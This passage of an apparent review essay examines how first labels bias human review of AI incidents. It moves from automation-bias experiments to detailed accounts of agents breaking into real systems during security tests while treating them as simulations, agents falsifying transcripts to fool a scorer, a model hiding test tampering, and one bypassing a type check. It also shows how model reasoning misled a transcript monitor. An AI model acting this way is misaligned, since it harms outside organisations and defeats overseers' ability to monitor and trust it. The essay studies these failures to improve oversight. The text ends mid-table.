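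Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led students to rely on the tool too much. But the rules involving the tool's weaknesses may also have been harder, and students who saw those rules first may have worked on them before they got tired.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani et al., 2026) found much weaker effects in two larger experiments with 713 participants in total. Each participant saw blurred photographs of people, with a box marking where an image classifier had supposedly found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it was wrong.

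In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images, and the classifier's box was correct in 60% of them. For one group the classifier improved from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it declined from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. All three groups placed the boxes about equally well. Order had a clear effect only on difficult images with a misplaced box. On those images, the final box overlapped its original position by an average of 19% among people who saw most of the errors early, compared with 24% in each of the other groups.

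The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions. The classifier was 40%, 60% or 80% correct in the first session. Participants then heard that it had been updated, and everyone saw the same second session, in which it was 60% correct. The three groups agreed with it at almost identical rates in the second session, at 63%, 62% and 61%. Order also didn't affect how accurate or trustworthy participants thought the classifier was in either experiment. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. Because every participant heard about the update, the experiment can't show whether the announcement made the difference.

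The two teams disagree about whether early experience seriously affects people's work. Pesenti and colleagues point out that Nourani's students chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the tool, whereas their own participants saw a fixed series and corrected every mistake they noticed. They also cite an earlier experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, which let users correct a model and found no effect of order on trust.

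The effort of checking may also matter. Anyone can look at a photograph and see roughly where the face is, but a student who doubted the search tool might have had to watch many videos. People have more reason to rely on their impression of a system when checking its output is slow, which would also fit the small effect Pesenti found on difficult images. Checking a long agent transcript is more like checking a collection of videos than a single photograph, so the reassuring result may not apply to people who review transcripts. Neither team tested this explanation.

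### Warnings that an AI may be wrong

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 participants. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. In the first phase, a simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

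In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the other two, they warned some participants in general terms that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Information given | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
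|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, AI never on | 4% | 6% |

Participants continued to make the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off, which Vicente and Matute call acquired bias. Warned participants did so less often in all three experiments, but the evidence is strongest in the second. In the first, the only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no information, and it appeared only in the second half of the phase with the AI on. Vicente and Matute advise stressing an AI's errors over its accuracy, but the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

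The third experiment repeated the second and found no clear benefit from the warning while the AI was on. Once it was off, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning worked. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly. Together, the experiments suggest that a warning can reduce acquired bias, but not reliably or completely.

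Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough either. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who had used the AI said they noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. The last phase also included samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, a warning made no clear difference to how often participants classified these samples as the AI would have. A reviewer with an ambiguous transcript is in a similar position, so a standing notice that "this monitor may be wrong" would probably help little.

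### When following advice is reasonable

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, questions whether people who follow bad advice are biased, and criticises two experiments that Rastogi and colleagues published in 2022. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 85% accurate. It was 85% accurate in the training examples, where the workers saw the correct answers. In the main task of the first experiment, however, the researchers reversed eight of its 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. In the second, they withheld three useful facts about each student from the AI, and it was right about 60% of the time.

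Rastogi and colleagues attributed the workers' mistakes to anchoring. In the first experiment, workers with 25 seconds per prediction rejected wrong advice more often than those with less time, which could mean that the extra time let them adjust away from the AI's answer. In the second, people without AI help did better than people with it on the cases where the AI was wrong. Collins replies that the workers treated the AI's answer as strong evidence because the researchers had told them to. If so, they were using information that turned out to be false, and "anchoring bias" is the wrong name for that.

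The arithmetic supports Collins. Suppose a worker would be right 60% of the time alone, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 79% of the time, so the worker should usually accept the AI's answer. Workers with AI help also did better than those without it when the AI was right. Collins notes that every change that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow good advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. If we count only the cases where the AI is wrong, almost any use of its advice will look like a bias.

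Collins thinks people more often make the opposite mistake and depart too far from good advice. A review of 106 experiments on people working with AI, which both Collins and Recchia cite, found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two did alone.

The objection is convincing for the experiments it targets but doesn't refute the others. Vicente and Matute's participants had a clear rule and could see the cells. People working without the AI misclassified only 4% of the samples in question, so participants had little reason to defer to the AI on those samples. Sensible deference also can't explain why Recchia's participants grew more confident after their research. They could already account for GPT-4's reputation in their second estimate, so only what they found online could justify a further rise.

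Varying when people see the advice would test anchoring better, because the timing adds no evidence about whether the advice is right. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI more often when they saw its decision before forming their own. This shows that timing affects agreement, but not which order gives better judgements. People can also stick to their own first answer. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment on whether debugging an AI system helps people decide when to rely on it, participants whose first decision differed from the AI's advice tended to trust themselves more than they should have.

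By Collins's standard, the heading "possible sabotage" may deserve much less weight than the monitor's accuracy suggests. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 85% of sabotage cases and 85% of innocent ones, and one deletion in twenty is sabotage. Only about 23% of the deletions it labels as sabotage would then be sabotage. A reviewer who read "85% accurate" as an 85% chance of sabotage would make a serious mistake, though strictly it would be base-rate neglect rather than anchoring.

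### What people who oversee agents can see

Participants in these experiments usually judged one answer or one image, whereas someone who oversees an agent may face thousands of words of logs. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on routine research tasks. The team examines the agents' outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching them work.

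One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its results fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. They discovered the error only when they reviewed its steps. The agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Accepting the result based on the output alone would have been premature closure.

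The lead researcher had a quick check for another task, in which an agent had to identify when a fly's legs were on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if a plot of their positions doesn't show two lines moving in opposite directions, something has gone wrong. But this check doesn't catch every fault. One programming language the laboratory uses numbers video frames from zero and another from one. An agent that overlooks this can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the code will still run and the plot will still look normal.

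A complete record doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to read it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages (7,230 words) to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Like Shaffer Shane and colleagues, they warn against relying on a model's own account of its reasoning. They recommend showing overseers the few signs that would reveal a serious failure in time to act on it. Their advice makes sense for a familiar task like the leg analysis, where the researcher knew what a healthy result looked like, but it is harder to follow for an anomaly that nobody anticipated.

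The laboratory examples show how a reviewer can be misled, but not how often. Mitchell, Passi and colleagues describe similar habits among software developers. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who must approve one action after another also stop paying close attention. The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain alert to automation bias, but these habits suggest that staying alert is difficult.

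### Diagnosing a fault that already has a label

The experiments so far have tested whether people trust an answer, but not whether they can explain an event that already has a label. A search of research on AI oversight, software debugging and security incidents found no experiment that showed people the same AI anomaly under different labels and measured how well they identified its cause.

The closest experiment comes from digital forensics, where examiners search computers and other devices for evidence. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror recruited 53 examiners from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. The examiners analysed the same evidence but received different background information about the case. They recorded the most observations when that information suggested guilt and the fewest when it suggested innocence, according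 to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law. Bastian reports in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability* that the examiners' analyses were often inconsistent with one another.

This resembles how patient histories affected what radiologists reported from chest films. But the number of observations doesn't show which examiners were more accurate. Those who expected guilt may have searched more thoroughly, or those who expected innocence may have stopped too soon.

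In software debugging, *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) comes close to testing the effect of a wrong label. Developers worked through four real faults in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They saw a diagnostic tool's verdict for two of the faults and only ordinary evidence, such as logs, for the other two. In three of the four cases, the tool named the right category of fault but the wrong root cause. The researchers wanted to know whether such a partly correct diagnosis could still guide a repair. Because the right category and the wrong cause always appeared together, the design can't isolate the harm done by the wrong cause. Each developer also saw only two faults per condition, and the researchers did not treat the comparison as a hypothesis test.

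Code review is less directly relevant, because reviewers look for faults in a program rather than explain an incident. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an automatically generated review. The study examined how the generated review affected the problems they found, the time they took and their confidence.

Security analysts' work is closer to the reviewer's because they investigate alerts that software has already classified. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built while working inside a security operations centre. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted reports, but analysts made the final decisions and were told to treat its output as support, not as an authoritative judgement. Because the analysts chose when to use it, comparing cases with and without it would not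 show whether its drafts changed their conclusions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets out a controlled experiment with 40 participants on how alerts should display confidence, but leaves it for future work.

Some researchers who diagnose failures in AI agents already work with labels in view. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), one researcher checked automatic labels on 90 records of agents' work, such as whether the agent had recovered from a fault and whether it had verified its answer. The researcher could see the labels throughout and, for 67 of the records, confirmed all of them in a single step. This procedure favours agreement, as noted in the article. Even so, the researcher disagreed with the verification label 14 times, mostly because the software had counted any repeated use of a calculator as a check. No second reviewer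 worked without the labels, so the study doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used a stricter procedure. Two groups independently examined the same 104 records without seeing earlier verdicts. When the automatic score marked an agent as having failed, they had to decide whether the agent, the scoring software or the task itself was at fault, which is very close to a reviewer's job. If some of them had also seen a suggested cause, chosen at random, the study would have filled the gap by measuring how a suggestion affects the diagnosis.

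People's judgements about what caused an AI incident depend on how much independence the AI had. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read descriptions of harmful events and rated how much each party had caused them. When the AI had little independence, the average rating was 86 for the human and 54 for the AI. When it had more, the ratings were 38 and 73. This difference is reasonable because the facts differed, and participants did not have to discover what had happened. But it suggests that a label implying an agent acted on its own could shift blame towards the agent before anyone has established that it did.

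Automation bias could also push a reviewer in either direction. In the experiments on trust, it makes people believe the system they are checking. When a monitor reports that an agent has committed sabotage, the reviewer has two systems to judge, and the same tendency could make them believe either the monitor's accusation or the agent's innocent explanation. A warning that "AI can be wrong" would apply equally to both.

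## AI incidents whose first explanation was later revised

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic explained the same security incidents three times in six weeks, and its account shifted from a fault in the test set-up towards faults in its models. The incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's test machines and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models, all versions of Claude, that they had no internet access. However, a misconfiguration in a test environment belonging to an outside company, Irregular, gave them access, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

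### Three explanations in six weeks

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had found three incidents by the next day, and a week after starting the search it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In it, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. According to the report, misleading instructions led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise, and their error was "arguably" reasonable.

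A month later, on August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named both operational and alignment causes. Security had failed, and the models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also listed open questions, including whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

In its full assessment of September 9, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said.

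The July explanation was true but incomplete. The revised explanation added a cause without removing the original one, just as a wrong path setting would only partly explain a deleted module if the agent had also misbehaved. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been sealed. In a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to quit, but another misconfiguration prevented it. It then looked elsewhere, and tried to give up seven more times during the run.

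Anthropic examined its own decisions as well as the models' behaviour, a step that Nguyen and colleagues fear the word "misaligned" discourages. It had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, and only one was trained on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries and accept failure. Anthropic released the other, partly because employees found it more usable. It found no single root cause for the incidents, but is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

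At least one news report does not seem to have presented the July explanation as established fact. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed to Anthropic the claim that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connected, and the headline named no cause.

### Contrary evidence in the July report

The July report already contained much of the evidence for the later conclusion. In all four runs of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system it had reached was real, but this never led it to stop. Twice it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

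Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned that this concern didn't apply. It didn't recognise the genuine certificates securing its connections, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. When outside security scanners ran the software, it treated them as scripted actors. Anthropic had already commented in July that a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths the model went to, that this was no longer just a test.

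Anthropic had seen and published these facts, but it used them differently in the two reports. In July, it used them to illustrate the model's false belief, which it treated as the explanation for the attack. By September, it was asking how the model had formed that belief and why so much contrary evidence had not changed it. A false belief can be an honest mistake, but if it results from motivated reasoning in favor of continuing, it is part of what needs explaining.

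The third model in the July report, an unreleased research model, stopped its attack after recognising a real company. Anthropic noted that this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. When Anthropic later reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the single good outcome had made it look more careful than it was. It might still have stopped eventually, since small chances of stopping add up if each decision is fairly independent of the last.

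The revision reflected worse on some models than on others. In July, Anthropic described only Opus 4.7 as continuing after learning that its target was probably real. In September, Anthropic was more worried about Mythos 5, which had kept saying that it was in a simulation and mostly carried on despite signs that its surroundings were real. Opus 4.7 had turned out to respond to signs that it lacked permission.

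### The tests behind the revision

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run (the result of running a command or opening a page), one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this only three times, about 1% of the time. It had described the output as part of a simulation 72% of the time and otherwise had not addressed the question.

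Some of this gap comes from the method. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output looked real, while the model in the run had to raise the question itself. But even among the outputs the model did judge, it called fewer than 2% real. The comparison is fairer for the unreleased research model, because Anthropic looked at a stretch of the run in which that model was actively investigating whether the internet was real. Copies judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to a real system, while the model itself judged that 31% did.

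A more serious objection is that context is also evidence. The model had been told that it had no internet access, and a good simulation is supposed to look real. If, to use invented numbers, 79% of outputs look real on the real internet and 60% do in a good simulation, one real-looking output should hardly change anyone's mind. But a hundred independent outputs, 79 of them real-looking, would favour the real internet by more than 3,000 to one. The outputs aren't fully independent, because someone who builds one convincing fake website will probably build the others to the same standard. Still, a model that dismisses each sign separately never considers their combined weight, and a reviewer reading a long transcript can make the same error.

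Anthropic therefore also changed the evidence and reran the models from chosen points in their transcripts.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real system | Said the target might be real far more often (about 88% against 11%), but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated alternative |
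| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Acted against the target in 67% of runs, against 69% with no change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note forbidding access | Never acted |
| Research model | Company details made to look fictional | Never backed off, against 5.5% with no change |
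| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | Always backed off |

Making Mythos 5 doubt that everything was simulated did not make it attack less, which suggests that its belief in a simulation was not its only reason for attacking. However, "this might be real" is weaker than "this is real", and stating outright that the situation was real did stop the model from using its original route. Mythos 5 apparently had to be nearly certain of this before it would stop. That fits recklessness better than a deliberate lie, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

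The results for Opus 4.7 partly support the July report. The model had assumed it had permission and held back when the transcript contradicted this, but it was at fault for not checking. In reruns of key moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of cases. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that it was not authorised.

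Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, even though it had seen more signs that the internet was real. The figure then jumped to about 40% after the model's earlier history was condensed to save space. An earlier condensation had no such effect, so the jump is only weak evidence that the accumulated history was distorting the answers.

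Similarly, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before its next step, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

Evidence from the model's internal activity is weaker. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in words. On 44 of the 234 occasions when Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the tool's description suggested that they were real. The tool's descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

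Despite its regrets about July, Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the reruns, because researchers have the most experience with those two kinds of evidence. For this dispute, the reruns seem to me the better evidence, since they don't depend on the model accurately reporting why it acted. However, each rerun begins partway through a transcript that already contains the model's earlier conduct, so the model may just continue that behavior.

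Recreating the whole situation from scratch avoids this problem, but the model can then recognize that the situation is fake. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. The simulation shows that Mythos 5 is more likely than the newer models to do harm when it has the excuse that a situation is fake. It can't show what any of them would do in a situation they recognized as real.

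### A monitor that believed the model

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor uses another Claude model to read transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, which led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

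Removing the reasoning would have been a mistake in the case of the research model. The monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm the model was causing. Reading the evidence without the model's commentary is useful as a second check but a poor substitute for reading the commentary.

The idea that everything was simulated came from Anthropic's own prompt. Mythos 5 repeated it, the monitor accepted it from Mythos 5, and in July Anthropic read it in the transcript as evidence of what the model believed. By then, Anthropic's own claim looked like it had independent support. This resembles diagnostic momentum, except that machines as well as people passed the label along.

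People can also be too quick to conclude that a monitor is wrong. In its August post, Anthropic disclosed that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic gave no rate and did not explain the reviewers' mistakes, but by that spring flawed environments were turning up faster than staff could filter or fix them. This is one of the few direct reports of people misjudging alerts about AI systems. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

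### Whether this was anchoring

The change between July and September closely fits the pattern of anchoring followed by correction, though other explanations fit it too. Anthropic knew that the environment was misconfigured, the misconfiguration explained a great deal, and evidence of something more had little influence on the first conclusion.

Anthropic's own explanation is haste. It wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and it had a week to read transcripts of runs that each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Haste accounts for the lack of tests, but it doesn't explain why the verdict leaned towards an operational failure, since a hurried reviewer could equally have written "cause not yet known".

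New analyses explain why Anthropic was more confident in September. They explain the change in direction less well, because Anthropic was already naming alignment causes in August, while the reruns and the work on the models' internal activity were still under way. Rereading the transcripts may have been enough to prompt that change, although Anthropic may also have had early results by then.

Anthropic's interests do little to explain why it revised the July verdict, because a commercial or political motive can be found for either verdict. A misconfigured test is less embarrassing than a misaligned product, and Anthropic ended the July report by comparing the incidents favourably with OpenAI's. The much more damaging account it published later could also have served its interests. Anthropic had arranged for METR to see the transcripts, so it may have preferred to correct itself before others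 did, and it cites the incidents in support of its call for AI companies to slow down together.

Honest updating also explains the revision well. In July, Anthropic wrote that the line between operational and alignment failures was not sharp, promised to update its account, and was already discussing an outside review. It had confirmed the misconfiguration, so it had good reason to start with a high prior for that explanation. Anthropic also kept looking, so "premature closure" is the wrong term. It found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million.

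I think Anthropic gave too much weight in July to the models' stated beliefs, and that its report contained enough evidence to show this. Showing that the reviewers were anchored would require their dated notes, or a second group that had read the same transcripts without knowing about the misconfiguration. Hindsight may also distort judgments of the July report, as Zwaan and colleagues found it did with physicians, because anyone who reads that report after the September one knows that Anthropic withdrew its first verdict.

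The September verdict could also be revised. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant and about what it means for a model to hold a belief. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Searches in early December 2026 found no METR report on the incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

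A case report like this can prove that something is possible, but not how often it happens. One transcript is enough to show that a model's reasoning can undermine a monitor, and one withdrawn verdict is enough to show that a developer with full access to the record can misjudge it. A developer whose first explanation was right has nothing to withdraw, so the cases that attract attention are mostly those in which it was wrong. A case report also lacks a comparison group. Researchers in Basel could compare students who had heard a wrong diagnosis with students who had heard none, but nobody can rerun Anthropic's July review without the reviewers knowing about the misconfiguration.

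### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, conducted with help from another research group, Redwood Research. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

Their findings surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the three. She had supposed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had launched several others. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were probably garbled, and that the obvious motive was to steal the answers to the security test the agents were taking.

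About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had obtained the answers properly. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running such a check. A reviewer who considered every ordinary motive for stealing data could still have missed the agents' false belief about how the test was scored.

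Cotra's initial expectations were wrong, though unlike Anthropic's July verdict, they were never published as a finding. Correcting them took several visits and a broader set of transcripts. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find relevant material quickly, but it meant that one idea of what had happened determined which evidence the investigators saw. On the second visit, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to agents in their transcripts. For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for any agent that had used the main message board, and the resulting set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages.

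On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues discovered that agents had disguised some of the commands in their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also found that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had gone on to direct much of the work. After the second visit, they had sent OpenAI a substantially revised report and had been willing to publish on the evidence they had, with its limits stated. If OpenAI had not invited them back, that version would have left out the falsified records.

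The agents wanted to falsify their transcripts to fool the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. A falsified transcript has the same effect on a human reader either way. All the false entries the investigators found were obvious small tests, but those are also the easiest kind to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if the agents had also managed undetectable forgeries, there should have been some intermediate cases, and they saw none. The argument is reasonable, but the agents' methods improved markedly within two days, which left little time for intermediate cases to accumulate. The investigators do not rule out having missed some false entries.

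#### Depending on an AI analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators could read only a small part themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model.

The analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another copy of the analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the agent had obtained approval from the other agents. Those agents were also attackers, so their approval did not excuse the change, and the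 second review was not independent because it came from the same model. Mythos 5's reasoning had misled Anthropic's monitor in a similar way.

The analyst also made ordinary mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that its biases may have made the agents seem less deceptive or better coordinated than they were. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no team of people could have read the material in six days.

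#### What the investigators could not do

OpenAI set the period and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, or a later compromise of its systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

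The investigators could not run the main model, which was the most important limit on explaining the agents' motives. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that the company had made inaccessible after the incident. Anthropic could change a line in a transcript and see whether Mythos 5 still went ahead, but Wijk and colleagues had to rely mostly on what the agents wrote at the time, the kind of evidence Anthropic regretted trusting in July.

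An AI analyst tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. There is good evidence that the scorer was a major motive and that the agents weren't only trying to steal answers, but the balance between the two motives is much less certain.

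### Counting incidents under one label

A collection of hundreds of cases can still have the weaknesses of a single case report. Shaffer Shane and colleagues gathered 698 "scheming-related" incidents from transcripts that people had posted on X. To be counted, an incident had to seem strange enough for a user to post it, often with their own explanation. The researchers' search then had to find the post, and an automated classifier had to label it as scheming.

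Those steps can introduce errors in both directions. A user who writes "it lied to me" supplies a first interpretation along with the evidence, and may leave out the instruction that would explain the agent's behaviour. A classifier may wrongly clear a model that gives an innocent explanation of its own behaviour, as Anthropic's monitor did. The classifier's instruction to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors makes false accusations less likely and missed cases more likely. Nobody knows by how much, so the total can't simply be adjusted.

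The label an incident receives can depend heavily on when someone applies it. A researcher who classified Anthropic's incidents on July 31, using the company's own account, would probably have recorded three operational failures. After September 9, the same researcher would have recorded misalignment, though the transcripts had not changed. "Scheming" would still have been doubtful, because Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. A post on X usually contains far less evidence than Anthropic had in July.

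The count still shows that people are publicly reporting many episodes that fit a stated description, and it gives investigators cases to examine. If the search and the classifier stay the same, a sharp rise is a reason to look for a cause. That cause could be a change in the models, wider use of agents, or a greater willingness to post about such episodes.

Readers also can't tell from the count how many of the 698 incidents would keep their label after a proper investigation. For example, the coding tool that wiped a drive may only have been incompetent. Rerunning it with a clearer request could help settle that, but a screenshot doesn't contain enough information to set up a rerun.

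## Experiments that separate confusion from deliberate misbehaviour in models

With a saved transcript and access to the model, researchers can test explanations against one another instead of picking the one that best fits the transcript. In model forensics, a method published in 2026, investigators start by reading the chain of thought from many runs and listing each reason the model might have had for its action. They derive a prediction from each reason, change the prompt or the setting so that the predictions differ, and compare how often the model misbehaves with and without the change.

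In the case of the deleted module, the agent mentioned delays in its chain of thought. If it only wanted a faster service, it should leave the module in place once the engineer writes in the notes that logging takes almost no time. If it wanted to hide its actions, this information should make little difference.

*Model Incrimination* uses the chain of thought as a source of ideas, not as proof, but losing it would still be serious. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that investigators need the reasoning to know which questions to ask, so even a monitor that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model could not replace it.

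Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's behaviour, so investigators look for agreement among several independent experiments. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson studied a case in which DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made a maths test too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked R1 whether it had seen anything suspicious, it hid the tampering in 46.9% of runs. Its reasoning suggested two motives, objection to the weapons and consistency with its earlier copy.

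When the researchers changed who had tampered with the test from an earlier copy of R1 to a whistleblowing employee, R1's deception rate fell to 7.4%. This suggests that the weapons weren't the main reason for the deception, since in that case it shouldn't have mattered who the tamperer was. R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that the difference wasn't due to R1 trusting its own copy more. In a further test, the researchers rejected sentences about the copy's identity as R1 wrote them and made it write others. Deception fell only to 33.0%, so the wish for consistency either explains only part of the behaviour or affects R1 without R1 stating it.

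### Kimi and the type errors

The worked example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers asked it to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) to a software library, and then to commit a small file, which means saving it to the project's history. The library already had a great many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could fix them all or break its instructions by bypassing the check, which it did in 13% of runs. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

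| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
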